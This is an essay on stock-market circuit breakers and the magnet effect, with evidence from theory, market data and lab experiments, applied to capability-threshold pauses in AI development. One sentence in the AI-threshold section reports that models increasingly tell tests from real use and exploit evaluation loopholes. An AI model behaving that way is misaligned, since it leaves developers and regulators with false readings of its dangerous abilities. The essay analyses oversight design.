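# What evidence on trading halts implies for threshold-triggered pauses in AI development

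## How trading halts and AI capability thresholds work

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops trading on an exchange when a price or an index moves past a preset limit. US stock exchanges have had one since 1988, and most other large markets have since adopted a version. Some AI developers and policy proposals use a similar rule that stops development until safeguards are ready if a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability.

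Both rules announce the stop in advance, so people may behave differently as it approaches, a possibility economists have studied in markets for decades. Traders who fear that a halt will trap them may hurry to sell before it, pushing the price toward the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. Traders may also hold back. An AI developer who expects a pause could likewise hurry or hold back, but how far the market evidence applies to that choice depends on how similar the two rules are.

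### The crash of 1987 and the first circuit breaker

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. President Reagan appointed a commission led by Nicholas Brady, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), to explain the crash. The commission traced much of the selling to a handful of institutions. Some of them used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits a fund's losses by selling stock-index futures (contracts that track the value of an index) as prices fall. On the day of the crash three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Other firms expected more of this selling and sold ahead of it. On the commission's account, then, the crash came partly from traders acting early on a mechanical rule they could predict, though Kodres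 notes in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that later studies have questioned how much portfolio insurance mattered.

The commission recommended circuit breakers, arguing mainly that the market had halted even without them. The New York Stock Exchange's electronic order system clogged, communication lines jammed, some market makers stopped responding, and exchanges suspended individual stocks case by case. The commission thought it was better to design a halt beforehand than to rely on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". It also wanted the halt to cover stocks, futures and options together, because traders who cannot sell in one of these markets turn to the others.

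*Circuit breakers* (Moser, 1990) describes the first version of the New York rule, under which a 250-point fall in the Dow closed the market for one hour and a 400-point fall closed it for two. The weakness of limits set in points was that they represented smaller percentage falls as the index rose. When the breaker first tripped, on 27 October 1997, the lower limit was 350 points, a fall of only 4.54%, according to *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017). The exchanges later switched to percentage limits and set them much wider.

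### The present US rule

The rule now follows the S&P 500, a broader index of large US companies, and compares it with the previous day's closing value. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists three levels, at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. If the index closed at 5,000 yesterday, today's limits are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000, which anyone can work out before the market opens.

If the index touches 4,650 at 10:40 a.m., trading in all US stocks and stock options stops for at least 15 minutes. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the halt. Each stock then reopens through an auction, which gathers the waiting orders and fills them at a single price. The halt can last longer than 15 minutes if the first auction attempt fails. On NYSE Arca, one of the group's electronic exchanges, the auction price has to fall within a preset range. If no such price exists, the exchange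 widens the range and tries again five minutes later.

Each of the first two levels can halt trading only once a day. If the market reopens and the index recovers, then drops back through 4,650, trading continues unless the index falls to 4,350. Neither level applies after 3:25 p.m., because a 15-minute halt would leave little time before the 4 p.m. close. A fall to 4,000 at any time ends trading for the day, and the market opens at its usual time the next morning. Rises in the index never trigger a halt.

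These halts are meant to slow very rapid price declines, not to hold prices up. EDGA, another US exchange, described them in a 2011 Federal Register notice as a "speed bump" that leaves the market free to settle at a new level. If prices keep falling after a halt, the halt has not necessarily failed at its purpose, which makes success hard to define.

### Price limits, single-stock pauses and volatility interruptions

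Exchanges have other devices that resemble the market-wide circuit breaker, and studies of one do not automatically apply to another.

A price limit forbids trades outside a daily price range but lets trading continue inside it. Futures exchanges have used price limits for about a century, partly because they cap what a losing trader has to pay in on any one day. A price limit can stop a market as thoroughly as a halt does. If the price that would balance supply and demand lies below the floor, nobody wants to buy at the floor, and trading stops until the next day. Moser offers another explanation for the adoption of price limits, which is that US futures exchanges tended to introduce them when the government was threatening closer regulation.

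US exchanges also pause single stocks. Under a system called limit up-limit down, each stock has a price band around its average price over the preceding five minutes. The width is commonly 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on the stock, and it doubles near the open and the close. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a mixture of a price limit and a halt. The band limits both rises and falls. Because it moves with the price, a stock can fall a long way without a pause if it falls slowly enough.

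European exchanges rely on volatility interruptions, which halt trading in one security for a few minutes and usually end in an auction. The trigger may be a jump from the last traded price or a larger drift from an earlier reference price, such as the previous close. These interruptions differ from the US market-wide rule in that only around half of the European venues Guillaumie and colleagues examined publish their thresholds, and the auction typically ends at a random moment. A trader on a venue with unpublished thresholds may know that a halt is possible without knowing what price move would trigger it or exactly when it would end.

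Volatility interruptions are also very common. Guillaumie and colleagues counted 8,896 of them in nine months of 2016, in a sample of 10,000 instruments. The US market-wide breaker tripped on one day between 1988 and the start of 2020, and then four times in March 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. China's regulator withdrew a similar rule in January 2016, during the rule's first week. Most of the data therefore concerns brief halts in single securities, with little on market-wide halts, which most resemble an industry-wide stop in AI.

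The US arrangements are still changing. Graham (2026) reports in *Equity exchanges prepare for 23/5 trading on Sunday* that several exchanges plan to start trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on Sunday 6 December 2026. They have chosen temporary price limits for the overnight hours, initially 20% above and below two reference prices, while they collect data on overnight trading.

### The case for halting, and the basic objection

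*Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) gives the best-known explanation of how halting trading can help a market. It starts from the premise that traders must commit to an order before they know everything relevant to it.

An investor who thinks a share is worth $90 might see it quoted at $85 during a crash. A market order, which buys at whatever price is available, might fill at $95 if the quote is out of date. A limit order at $85 avoids that, but it is most likely to fill when bad news has just made the share worth $75. Both orders are risky even if the investor has judged the company correctly, so it is sensible to stay out. If enough buyers do, a wave of selling drives the price well below the level that would balance supply and demand if everyone could see everyone else's orders. Greenwald and Stein conclude that a properly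 designed circuit breaker may help a market absorb such a large shock. A halt followed by an auction gives hesitant buyers a better idea of the price they will get.

In *Trading Halts and Price Limits* (1988), Albert Kyle likewise argued that suspending trade calms a market and helps resolve its tensions. Part of the reason is that finding buyers takes time. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms wanted exchanges to publicize the surplus of sell orders during a halt to attract investors looking for cheap stocks. It also wanted firms to have time to settle their debts and confirm that everyone was solvent. These sources are less independent than they look, since Greenwald, Stein and Kyle all served on the Task Force's professional staff.

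The basic objection to a halt is that it blocks useful trades along with panicky ones. People sell in a falling market because they need cash, have to cut a risk they can no longer carry, or have learned something about what stocks are worth. Moser gives the example of 13 October 1989, when limits shut the market in S&P 500 futures during a sharp fall. About 2,000 sell orders worth $330 million were reportedly still waiting at the close. If institutions meant those orders to protect their stock holdings, as Moser supposes, that much stock went into the weekend unprotected.

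Chen and colleagues take the objection further. They argue that earlier defences of halts start by assuming a market that works badly, which makes it easy to conclude that someone should interrupt it. They start instead with a market without such defects, in which investors trade to share risk, and find that a circuit breaker leaves investors worse off.

Much of the disagreement stems from the different reasons prices fall. Guillaumie and colleagues distinguish swings that reflect new information about a security's value from temporary swings caused by sentiment or a sudden need for cash. Halts are better suited to temporary swings, because when the information is real, a halt only delays the adjustment. But a 7% fall triggers the rule in both cases.

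### Thresholds, if-then commitments and pauses in AI

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which a developer or a law requires a response. Under an if-then commitment, if a model reaches the threshold, named safeguards must be in place or work must stop. A pause is a stop to training or releasing more capable models. Adding safeguards while work continues does not count as a pause.

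Suppose a developer promises that if tests show one of its models can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen, it will train no stronger model until it can reliably block such requests and protect the model from theft. When a model crosses this threshold, training stops, and it resumes once both safeguards work. This is an if-then commitment that includes a pause. A promise only to add the safeguards before release would not include a pause, because training could continue while engineers built them.

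The distinction matters because a threshold often leads only to safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, records that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. Also in 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

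Rules that do require a stop differ in which developers they stop. An own-model trigger stops only the developer whose model crosses the threshold, while an industry-wide trigger stops every covered developer once any model crosses it. If developer A is a few months ahead of B and further ahead of C, an own-model trigger stops A first while B and C keep working, so the pause shrinks A's lead. An industry-wide trigger stops all three when A crosses. A then keeps its lead for as long as the others actually stop, and C has to halt even though its own models are far below the threshold. A may therefore want to avoid the threshold under an own-model trigger but might not mind reaching it under an industry-wide one.

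The trading halts described above all stop everyone in the affected stock or market, regardless of whose orders moved the price. They have no equivalent of the own-model trigger, so evidence from markets applies most directly to industry-wide rules. A company acting alone can bind only itself, so its voluntary promise to pause will normally use an own-model trigger. An industry-wide trigger requires a law or an agreement among rivals.

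| | US market-wide circuit breaker | AI capability threshold with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule measures | Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close | A model's dangerous abilities, judged from tests |
| Who measures it | Exchanges, from public prices | Usually the developer; a law could name someone else |
| Who must stop | Everyone trading US stocks and stock options | Own-model: the developer that crossed. Industry-wide: every covered developer |
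| For how long | At least 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | No fixed time |
| What restarts activity | The clock, then an auction | A judgement that the safeguards are ready |

The last two rows may matter most for how traders and developers behave before a stop. A trader stopped by a circuit breaker can expect to trade again within the hour or the next day. A paused developer has to wait for safeguards that may not exist yet, so the harm from being stopped is both larger and harder to estimate.

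The two triggers differ just as much in how they are measured. Every trader can see how close the S&P 500 is to the 7% fall that triggers a halt, and nobody disputes the calculation. An AI developer knows its own test results but has to guess at its rivals', and the results are uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a model could cross a capability threshold without its developer noticing.

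## Why a trigger might pull prices toward it: the theory of the magnet effect

Soon after US exchanges adopted circuit breakers, economists began to worry that the breakers could themselves cause some of the halts. Du, Liu and Rhee (2005), in *An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect*, trace the idea to a few papers from the early 1990s. Merton Miller wrote in 1991 that a breaker could be self-fulfilling if traders rush to get out as prices near the trigger. Even Greenwald and Stein, who argued for halts, acknowledged the criticism that a breaker might make a large fall self-reinforcing. These were more remarks than theories, and Du and colleagues found that even later studies were vague about what terms like "gravitation" and "acceleration" meant.

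### What counts as a magnet effect

The theory of the magnet effect is that a trigger's existence makes the price more likely to reach it. A test of this would compare two markets with the same traders, starting price and news, only one of which halts trading after a 7% fall. If a 7% fall is more likely in the market with the halt rule, there is a magnet effect. Chen and colleagues use a version of this definition, comparing the chance that the price reaches the threshold within 10 or 30 minutes with and without a breaker.

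In practice economists see only one of the two markets, so they can easily mistake something else for a magnet effect. The most basic mistake is to forget that prices are more likely to hit a limit when they are already close to it.

The size of that error is easy to work out for a driftless random walk, a simple model in which each small price move is as likely to be up as down, whatever came before. Let d be the distance to the limit and s the standard deviation of the price move over the period, a measure of how large the swings usually are. The chance that the price touches the limit at some point in the period is

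2Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. On its own, Φ(−d/s) is the chance that the price ends the period beyond the limit. The formula doubles it because a price that touches the limit partway through is equally likely to finish on either side. For every path that ends beyond the limit, another touches it and comes back.

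With s at 1%, the price has a 4.6% chance of hitting a limit 2% away. If the price then moves to 1% from the limit, the chance over another period of the same length is 31.7%, about seven times as high, even though no trader has changed their behavior.

Now suppose traders hurry because the limit is near, and this raises s to 1.5%. The chance of a hit from 1% away then rises from 31.7% to 50.5%. Only this last rise is a magnet effect, and only if the rule caused the larger swings. Markets tend to be more volatile on bad days whether or not they have a breaker, so high volatility near a limit is weak evidence of a magnet effect by itself.

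| Distance to the limit | Chance of a hit when s = 1% | Chance of a hit when s = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | under 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 4.6% | 18.2% |
| 1% | 31.7% | 50.5% |
| 0.25% | 80.3% | 86.8% |

The larger swings raise the chance of a hit most when the price is a moderate distance from the limit. They make little difference when it is 4% away, where a hit is unlikely either way, and not much at 0.25%, where the price will probably touch the limit anyway. In Chen and colleagues' model, the breaker also adds most to the chance of a hit at a moderate distance.

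Momentum is harder to rule out. A falling price may keep falling because news reaches traders gradually or because some traders follow trends. In the random walk, momentum adds a drift. If s stays at 1% but the price drifts down by 0.5% over the period, the chance of touching a limit 1% away rises from 31.7% to 49.0%. That increase is almost as large as the magnet effect in the example, even though no trader is reacting to the limit.

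Momentum also appears in markets without limits, so to tell it apart from a magnet effect, a study needs a comparison with prices that fell just as far where no limit applied. Drift doesn't rule out a magnet effect, since traders who sell early because of a limit also push the price steadily down. Du and colleagues suggest looking at trading volume as well. If the price speeds up near the limit but volume does not, few traders can be reacting to the limit, and any magnet effect must be very small.

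### Traders who bring their orders forward

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, turned the early worry into a model. In it, some traders, such as a fund that needs cash to pay departing clients, have to trade for reasons unrelated to the stock's value. They can choose when to trade, and would normally prefer a time when plenty of others are willing to take the other side. A circuit breaker makes waiting risky because the market may close first. These traders therefore trade sooner, in what Chen and colleagues describe as periods with "lower liquidity supply", when each order moves the price further.

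Suppose trading in a share stops once its price has fallen 5% in a day, and it is already down 3.5%. A fund has to sell a large block of shares before the close. Selling now, when there are few buyers, would push the price down another 2 percentage points. Selling in the afternoon, when there are more buyers, would push it down only 1 point. Without a halt rule, the fund waits, and if nothing else happens the share ends the day down 4.5%. With the rule, the fund worries that someone else's selling will stop trading before the afternoon, so it sells at once. Its own sale then pushes the price to the 5% limit and triggers the halt it was trying to avoid.

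Selling early is the fund's best choice given the rule, although without the rule it would have done better to wait. Experienced traders with accurate information would do the same, so the theory doesn't depend on investors panicking or misreading the news. Du and colleagues list the model's predictions for the period before a halt, including larger price swings, heavier trading and a higher chance of crossing the limit.

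Subrahmanyam also considers a stock that trades in a main market with many buyers and sellers and in a smaller "satellite" market, with a breaker that halts both. As traders move from the main market to the satellite, price swings and liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) both decrease in the main market and increase in the satellite. *Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam's later review for the UK government, gives a simpler version in which price moves in one market set off the breaker and investors take their trades to substitutes.

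The two-market version makes the theory harder to test. A researcher who looked only at the main market might see prices grow calmer near the limit and conclude that the rule was working, while the early selling went on in the other market.

### Two investors and a market about to close

Subrahmanyam assumes that some people have to trade. Chen and colleagues get a magnet effect without that assumption, using a model in which two investors disagree and one of them borrows.

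The model covers a single trading day. One stock pays a dividend at the end of the day, and everyone can follow the news about that dividend as it arrives. Two investors, each standing for a large group, disagree about how fast the dividend will grow. Both value their final wealth by its logarithm, which makes losing everything infinitely bad. The optimist uses leverage, borrowing from the pessimist to buy more stock than the optimist's own wealth would cover.

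Without a breaker, the price is an average of what the two investors think the stock is worth, and the richer investor counts for more. If the optimist has a share w of all wealth and values the stock at V₁, and the pessimist values it at V₂, the price is

1 / (w/V₁ + (1−w)/V₂)

The breaker closes the stock market for the rest of the day once the price falls to (1−α) times its opening level. If α is 5%, a stock that opens at $100 stops trading at $95.

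Now suppose bad news arrives, and the optimist values the stock at $96.50 while the pessimist values it at $95. If the optimist owns 90% of the wealth, the price without a breaker would be about $96.35 and trading would continue, but the breaker closes the market.

The reason is the optimist's debt. While the market is open, an investor who has borrowed can keep the debt below the value of the stock by selling some each time the price falls. Once the market closes, the investor cannot sell, and further bad news could leave the stock worth less than the debt. The optimist cannot accept any chance of that, and so has to sell enough stock to repay the whole debt before the market closes.

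Only the pessimist can buy the stock, and the pessimist will not pay more than $95, so the price has to fall to that level. In effect, the breaker trips when the pessimist's valuation reaches the limit, even though the pessimist owns just a tenth of the wealth.

As the price nears the limit, the optimist expects to have to sell and begins to cut back, which lowers the price before the market closes. Far from the limit, the price is almost the same as it would be without a breaker, but the gap widens as the price falls toward the limit. Near the limit, bad news lowers the price both because the dividend is worth less and because closure has become more likely, so the same amount of news moves the price more.

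In the main worked example, the news about the dividend has a daily volatility of 3%. The limit is 5% below the starting price, the optimist begins with 90% of the wealth, and the two valuations start 2% apart. Without a breaker, the stock's volatility never rises much above 3.2%. With one, it reaches 6% at the limit if a quarter of the day has passed. It peaks at 4.5% if three quarters have passed, because less time is left for the investors' disagreement to matter.

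Surprisingly, the breaker adds more to volatility when pessimists own less of the market. The normal price is then close to the optimists' valuation, so it has further to fall before pessimists will buy. A market where nearly everyone is confident can therefore be more exposed to this effect than one where opinion is evenly split.

In a version of the model where the disagreement changes during the day, the breaker makes gaps of more than 6% between the day's highest and lowest prices less common, but it makes gaps of 4.5% to 6% more common.

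The version published in 2024, with Hao Xing as a fourth author, is also less negative about welfare than the working paper. Chen and colleagues now conclude that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading is irrational speculation and how much shares risk. They still find a magnet effect, and report that their analysis of market data supports the model. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* uses a separate model, in which investors' estimates of the chance of a halt feed back into the price, and also finds that the existence of a breaker is enough to draw the price toward the trigger.

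Chen and colleagues use their result to warn regulators against choosing a limit by counting how often it would have tripped in the past. The count will be too low, because past prices come from a market in which nobody was reacting to a breaker. In the random-walk example, a regulator who sees that s has been 1% would expect a limit 2% away to trip about one day in 22. If the new rule raised s to 1.5% for the whole day, the limit would trip more than one day in six. The regulator would learn that the limit was much too tight only after the rule was in force.

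### Where the prediction weakens or reverses

The magnet effect in this model depends on the pessimist being needed as a buyer. If the optimist is rich enough to hold all the stock without borrowing, the optimist sets the price at closure, and a breaker can then make prices higher and less volatile. This case requires a large supply of safe assets, so that the pessimist has somewhere else to put money. Chen and colleagues think real markets have too few safe assets for this. They estimate that in 2016 the safe part of US corporate bonds was worth about 17% of the stock market, and that even with government bonds and similar assets added, the total was still smaller than the stock market.

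The assumption that the optimist has to repay all debt is also extreme. It holds because the dividend in the model could fall to almost nothing while the market is closed. Chen and colleagues tried a version in which the dividend could lose no more than about half its value, which lets the optimist keep some debt. The breaker still lowered prices and raised volatility when the optimist held 30% or 60% of the wealth, though a rich enough optimist could again set the price.

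A larger difference between the model and real markets is the length of the halt. In the model, the market stays closed until the end of the day, while the first two levels of the US rule stop trading for as little as 15 minutes. The model's magnet effect is weaker late in the day, when less time remains before the close, so a halt of a few minutes would probably produce a weaker effect too.

Some traders may also hold back. In his review for the UK government, Subrahmanyam describes his 1997 model of investors who know something about a stock that others will soon learn. They would like to place one large order before the news gets out, but that might trip the breaker and leave them unable to finish trading, so they place smaller ones. This makes a halt less likely, but it costs small investors money because dealers respond by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices for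 small orders. The informed investors have a reason to slow down because their own orders are large enough to set off the halt, whereas traders in the 1994 model have a reason to hurry because they expect others to cause it.

Investors may also sell early when there is no halt rule. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, model investors who might all need cash at the same time, either now or later. Each sale lowers the price for the next seller, so some investors sell now to get ahead of the others. If the need for cash never arises, those early sales were unnecessary.

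A halt can prevent some of this wasted selling. But a tight limit also caps the loss from selling early as a precaution. Bongaerts and colleagues find that when a later shock is possible but unlikely, a limit that is too tight encourages the selling it should prevent, whereas a tight limit is the best choice when a later shock is moderately likely. The same limit could therefore pull the price toward it in one market and steady the price in another.

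### What the theories need in order to work

Chen and colleagues expect their result to apply to other interruptions, including price limits and bans on short selling (selling borrowed shares), because these can also make investors less willing to hold risky positions. Traders in Subrahmanyam's model fear missing a trade, while the optimist in Chen and colleagues' model fears being stuck with a debt, but both theories rest on the same three conditions. None of these conditions is specific to stock markets, so one can also check whether they hold for a capability threshold in AI.

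1. People can see the stop coming. In both theories traders know that the rule exists and can judge how close the trigger is. They don't need to be certain, but their estimate of the chance of a stop has to rise as the trigger gets nearer. The test is whether the people affected could give a rough probability of a stop beforehand, and whether they would revise it as conditions changed.

2. Being caught in the stop is costly. The cost may be a trade that someone can no longer make or a position that they can no longer change. It should be greater when the stop lasts longer, and Vereckey notes that being unable to adjust a position is riskier when investors are very uncertain about what stocks are worth. One way to test for it is to ask whether people would give something up to be in a different position when the stop begins. If they would not, they have no reason to hurry.

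3. People can act early, and acting early brings the trigger closer. Selling does this in a stock market because the rule measures the price and selling lowers it. It does not happen in the main market of Subrahmanyam's two-market version, because the early orders go elsewhere. In any new setting, the test is to work out what people would do to prepare for the stop, and whether that would move the measured quantity toward the trigger, away from it or not at all.

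## What studies of real markets found about the magnet effect

Economists have looked for the magnet effect in share and futures prices since the 1990s, and they still disagree about whether it exists. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 studies, of which 21 found the effect and 12 did not. That majority means little by itself, because even studies of the same country disagree. Of the nine studies of mainland China, four found the effect and five did not.

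### Why the effect is hard to test

Market-wide trading halts are rare, and economists can't observe how the same day would have gone without the halt rule. They use each research design to make up for that missing comparison.

The simplest design tests whether another fall becomes more likely as the price nears the limit. Researchers record the distance to the limit, minute by minute or trade by trade. They then usually use a logit regression to estimate how much each factor, including that distance, changes the odds that the next trade will be at a lower price. This design needs data only from the market that has the rule, but that makes it hard to tell a magnet effect from momentum.

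Other researchers look for similar price moves where no limit applied, such as in the same stocks before the rule began or in stocks the rule did not cover. This is more convincing, as long as the two groups are alike.

A study's results also depend on whether it includes near-misses. Suppose ten stocks come within 1% of a limit. In seven, traders hold back and the price recovers, while the other three hit the limit after a burst of selling. A researcher who collects only the hits will see three bursts of selling and report a magnet effect, although the limit mostly calmed trading.

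Experimenters can avoid these problems by running a small market in a laboratory, once with a breaker and once without, though such a market is less realistic.

Studies of the magnet effect disagree even when they use data from within the trading day. In Sifat and Mohamad's list of 33 studies, 14 of the 21 that used such data found the effect, as did 7 of the 12 that used daily prices. Poor data might still explain some of the older disagreement, because a closing price cannot show what traders did in the minutes before a halt.

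### Halts of whole markets

On 27 October 1997, the New York Stock Exchange's circuit breaker tripped at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow had fallen 350 points. It tripped again at 3:30 p.m., at 550 points, and ended trading for the day. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) examined the orders traders placed and withdrew on the exchange that afternoon. According to Sifat and Mohamad's description of the study, traders cancelled an unusual number of buy orders in the nine minutes before the Dow came within six points of the first trigger.

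Those cancellations could produce a magnet effect even if no seller hurried, because each sale pushes the price down further when fewer buyers are waiting. But leaving a buy order open is risky in any fast decline, so buyers might have cancelled even if New York had had no circuit breaker, and one afternoon of trading isn't enough to tell.

China's experience looks more like a natural experiment. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the regulator announced the circuit-breaker rule on 4 December 2015 and that it took effect on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in either direction in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

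On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index hit the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. After the market reopened, it fell to the 7% limit in less than seven minutes, at 1:33 p.m. On 7 January it hit the 5% limit at 9:42 a.m. and the 7% limit at 9:58 a.m., after a 15-minute halt and about a minute of trading. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

Xiang and Lu studied these four halts in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets* (2023), using more than 30 million observations of trading in individual stocks. They ran over 150,000 logit regressions and found that share prices tended to fall further as the index approached its limits. The pattern remained after they controlled for momentum and each stock's own price limits. It was stronger for stocks that were risky, attracted a lot of attention or were hard to trade.

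Jian and colleagues studied the same days in the stock-index futures market and compared them with a period when no breaker existed but the index moved far enough to have tripped one. Their results are more mixed. As the index neared the limit, price jumps (sudden moves too large to be part of ordinary volatility) became more likely, but another fall did not, and ordinary volatility did not rise. In the comparison period, the size of the fall did not predict jumps. That difference is some of the best evidence that the rule itself changed how people traded.

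The two Chinese studies agree that there was a pull but disagree about its form. The Chinese data also point to a different mechanism from the one in New York in 1997, when waiting buyers left. Jian and colleagues found that in China more traders wanted to trade immediately, while the supply of waiting orders hardly changed. However, Sifat and Mohamad list another study of China's market-wide breaker, Hao (2016), that also used a comparison group and found no effect. The breaker rule lasted four trading days, too few to rule out coincidence.

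In 2015, the year before the Chinese rule began, the CSI 300 was at least 5% away from its previous close in 33 separate spells, which is a lot for one year. These spells added up to 1,767 of about 60,000 trading minutes, and defenders of the rule argue that the limits were not too tight because this was only 3% of the time. Share of time is the wrong measure, since a breaker trips as soon as the index touches the limit, however briefly it stays there.

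The defenders also found that in 2015 the index did not tend to continue from a 5% move to a 7% move, and concluded that there was no magnet effect between the two limits. But no breaker was in force that year, so those prices cannot show how traders respond to one. If anything, the finding supports the case for a magnet effect, because it makes ordinary momentum a less convincing explanation for what happened on 4 and 7 January.

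In the United States, Chen and colleagues tested their own model on futures that track the S&P 500. Vereckey reports that they used individual transactions from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest breaker at each moment. The results matched the model. As the distance shrank, trading volume rose, volatility rose at an increasing rate, and sharp falls became more common relative to sharp rises.

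It is weaker evidence that the breaker caused the change. The observations closest to the trigger come from the four days of halts in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, when volatility would have been high under any rule. Chen himself saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the trigger that month, and thought the market would probably have coped without the halts.

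Researchers came to a different view of the same four days in an analysis published by the exchanges' trade association. Using intraday trades and quotes, they found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading right before the halts. The exchanges fund the association and run the circuit breakers, so they have an interest in the result. That doesn't make the finding wrong, but it is a good reason for independent researchers to repeat the analysis.

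The two results may also be compatible. Volume and volatility could rise over several hours as a market falls, and traders could still become more cautious in the last few minutes. Chen and colleagues sorted their data by distance from the trigger, while the other researchers looked at the moments just before a halt.

### Limits and pauses in single stocks

Researchers can study thousands of events in single stocks. In an influential early study, Cho and colleagues (2003) used intraday prices from the Taiwan Stock Exchange in the late 1990s. They predicted each short-term price change from the changes just before it, allowing volatility to vary over time, and then tested whether prices near a limit moved toward it more than predicted. This method filters out much of the ordinary momentum.

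Cho and colleagues found that prices clearly sped up toward the upper limit, but only weakly toward the lower one. If panic selling explained the effect, we would expect the reverse. The result fits better with buyers who fear missing the rest of a rise, a motive that Sifat and Mohamad mention alongside the fear of being unable to trade.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2018) present the most direct challenge in *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, reporting the opposite of a magnet effect. For all ordinary shares traded in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2000 to 2011, they ran 85,725 logit regressions, one for each day on which a stock hit its limit after trading toward it. On days when a stock rose to its limit in a rising market, each 0.1% gain in one trade reduced the odds of an upward next trade by 22.6%. They found reversals of similar size on the way down.

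But recorded prices reverse like this in almost any market. Buyers who want to trade at once pay the slightly higher price that sellers ask, and sellers who want to trade at once accept the slightly lower price that buyers offer. As the two kinds of trade alternate, the recorded price bounces between those levels. If the limit was calming traders, the reversals should have grown stronger close to it, but the figure was still 22.6% once a stock was up 9%, one point short of the usual limit. Wan and colleagues' data therefore show little sign of either a magnet effect or a calming effect.

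Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found stronger evidence against a magnet effect. He studied 3,271 volatility interruptions on two large European exchanges. As the price neared the trigger, trading activity, volatility and the aggressiveness of orders all decreased, and falling prices began to reverse. The pattern was the same in stocks with a lot of high-frequency trading (very fast trading by computer) and in stocks with little.

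Clapham's sample includes only trading interruptions, so it leaves out near-misses in which prices recovered. That should make a magnet effect easier to find, but Clapham found none.

Two pairs of researchers studied the five-minute pauses that US exchanges introduced for single stocks in 2010 and reached different conclusions. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, compared all 1,513 pauses on NASDAQ from June 2010 to June 2014 with similar price moves in the same stocks before the rule existed. They found that volatility and volume rose more before the pauses than before the earlier price moves, and interpreted this as a magnet effect.

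But Hautsch and Horvath also found that some traders began placing orders against the price move before the pause started, but only when the rule was in force. They argue that a coming pause protects these traders, because someone who offers to buy a falling stock risks trading with people who know more, and is safer if a halt will soon give everyone time to catch up. So the same rule seems to have made prices swing more while encouraging some people to trade against the trend.

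Brogaard and Roshak (2016) studied the 2,000 largest US stocks before and after the rule, using stocks outside the rule for comparison. According to Sifat and Mohamad, the results suggest that well-informed traders held back near the limit to avoid triggering it. Hautsch and Horvath note that Brogaard and Roshak also found that extreme price moves were smaller under the rule.

The findings may differ because the two pairs of researchers chose their cases differently. Hautsch and Horvath started with pauses that happened, so they describe how trading looks before a halt. Brogaard and Roshak followed extreme price moves more generally, including those that turned back. The second approach comes closer to showing whether a trigger makes a halt more likely, and its results count against a magnet effect.

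### Laboratory markets

*Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents* (Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, 2002) describes nine small markets run for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. In each, eight traders, nearly all master's students, bought and sold certificates over 15 periods of up to four minutes. A certificate paid a dividend between $3.50 and $6.50 at the end of the period, averaging $5. There was a 50% chance that two of the traders knew the dividend in advance, and the others could not tell whether anyone did.

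Three of the markets had no breaker. In the other six, trading had a 50% chance of halting when the price was at least 10% away from $5, and a 90% chance when it was at least 20% away. The halt lasted 30 seconds in three of these markets and the rest of the period in the other three. All nine used the same sequence of dividends, so the experimenters could compare trading with and without a breaker under the same dividends, a comparison that real markets don't offer.

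When nobody knew the dividend, the price should have stayed near $5. It often moved away, apparently because traders mistook each other's guesses for knowledge, and the circuit breakers didn't prevent this. In the later periods, the markets with 30-second halts finished furthest from $5. Ackert and colleagues suggest that the halt gave traders time to dwell on meaningless information.

In an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, some traders always had private information, and people traded earlier when a halt looked likely. In the 2002 experiment, circuit breakers had no effect on the amount of trading when nobody had private information. The experiments therefore support the first step of the magnet effect theory, that people may trade early to beat a halt, but only under some conditions.

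These experiments are a mild test, though. The students earned $31.82 on average, and none of them had borrowed money to trade. A student still holding a certificate when the market closed collected the dividend a few minutes later. Students therefore lost very little if they were trapped, and had little reason to hurry to sell.

### South Korea's halts in 2026

South Korea's circuit breaker for the KOSPI, its main share index, has triggers at falls of 8%, 15% and 20%. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), each of the first two stops trading for 20 minutes, followed by a 10-minute auction, and the third closes the market for the day. By mid-July 2026 the breaker had tripped 13 times since 2000, and Financial News (2026) counted seven of those in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported four halts in July, a record.

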